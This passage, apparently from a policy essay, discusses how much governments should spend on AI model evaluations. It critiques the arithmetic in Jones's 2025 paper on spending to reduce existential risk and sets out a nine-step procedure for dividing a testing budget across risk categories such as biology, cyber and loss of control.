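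AISI's additional £120 million is about $160 million at the exchange rate Reuters used, or nearly six times CAISI's proposed budget. The British sum may cover several years, so the yearly gap could be much smaller.

### A top-down check on the total

The allocation rule builds a total from the bottom up. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts with the total instead and asks what share of its income a country should give up to make extinction less likely. Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

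In his model, people spend part of their income every year until a single moment of danger, and the removable part of the risk shrinks exponentially as they spend more. The detection curve has the same shape, but here the spending covers every way of reducing the risk, and testing is only a small part of it.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0% to 2% |
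| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10m | $5m to $15m |
| Years until the danger | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With no value placed on future generations, the best level of spending in the baseline is 15.8% of GDP a year. The average across 10 million simulations, with inputs drawn from ranges of values, is 8.1%. The best level is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, usually because the risk is low or spending does little to reduce it.

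The baseline result in the March 2025 version looks much too high, even on its own assumptions. Jones values the removal of a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years comes to about $134,000, and in the model this removes only a third of the risk. The equations appear to count only one of the ten years of spending. If all ten years count, the first dollar spent at the baseline prevents only about 42 cents of loss, so the best level of spending would be zero. In another case, Jones includes one future generation, which triples the benefit. The first dollar would then prevent about $1.27 of loss, so some spending would be worthwhile.

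A funder can make a simpler check with the $100,000 figure, which doesn't depend on those equations. At that value per person, removing a 1% risk of extinction for 340 million Americans would be worth about $34 trillion. The uncapped testing budget of $38.1 million would then pay for itself in a year if it removed about one-millionth of that risk, even if it prevented no smaller disasters.

Nobody has measured whether evaluations reach this target, although it sounds easy. At the baseline effectiveness in Jones's model, $38.1 million would remove a little under half a millionth. But that rate is an average over a programme as large as the whole economy. The first few million dollars, spent on the best available tests, should remove considerably more per dollar.

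The check suggests that tens of millions of dollars a year is a reasonable sum for a country to spend on evaluations, but it doesn't support applying Jones's percentages to testing. One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than 10,000 times CAISI's proposed budget. In the three-category example, further testing isn't worth its cost beyond $38.1 million, because by then testing has found most of what it can. Larger estimates of the stakes raise this limit only slowly. If every V were ten times as large, the rule would give about $73 million.

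### A budgeting procedure

A funder could put all this into practice as follows.

1. List the risk categories, and for each one write down which decision a test result could change and who would make it. Leave out any category where nobody can name one.
2. Estimate V for each category with a low, a middle and a high figure. To estimate k, ask experienced testers how much they would need to detect half of the dangerous models, and multiply their answer by 1.44.
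3. Look for tools, staff and secure facilities that several categories would use, and pay for the worthwhile ones first. Ask other governments and funders whether they have already built any of them.
4. Set aside a reserve for unforeseen dangers, with a date on which unspent money returns to the known categories.
5. Divide the rest with the formula, raising λ until the total fits the budget.
6. Subtract set-up costs and expected false alarms from each category's benefit. If a category would do less good than the same money elsewhere, drop it and run the formula again, or find a partner to share the cost.
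7. Repeat the calculation with the low and high values of V. Commit straight away to the amount that each category receives in every version, and hold back the rest until pilot results arrive. If V for loss of control could be either $40 million or $400 million, the funder in the example could commit $6.3 million to biology, $1.9 million to cyber and $3.2 million to loss of control, and keep $8.6 million back.
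8. Compare λ with the best available proposals for safeguards and public defences, and move money to whichever prevents more loss per dollar. If λ is still well above 1 after that, use it to argue for a larger budget.
9. Publish the estimates and the reasons for the split, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and recalculate when a new model or a trial result changes them.
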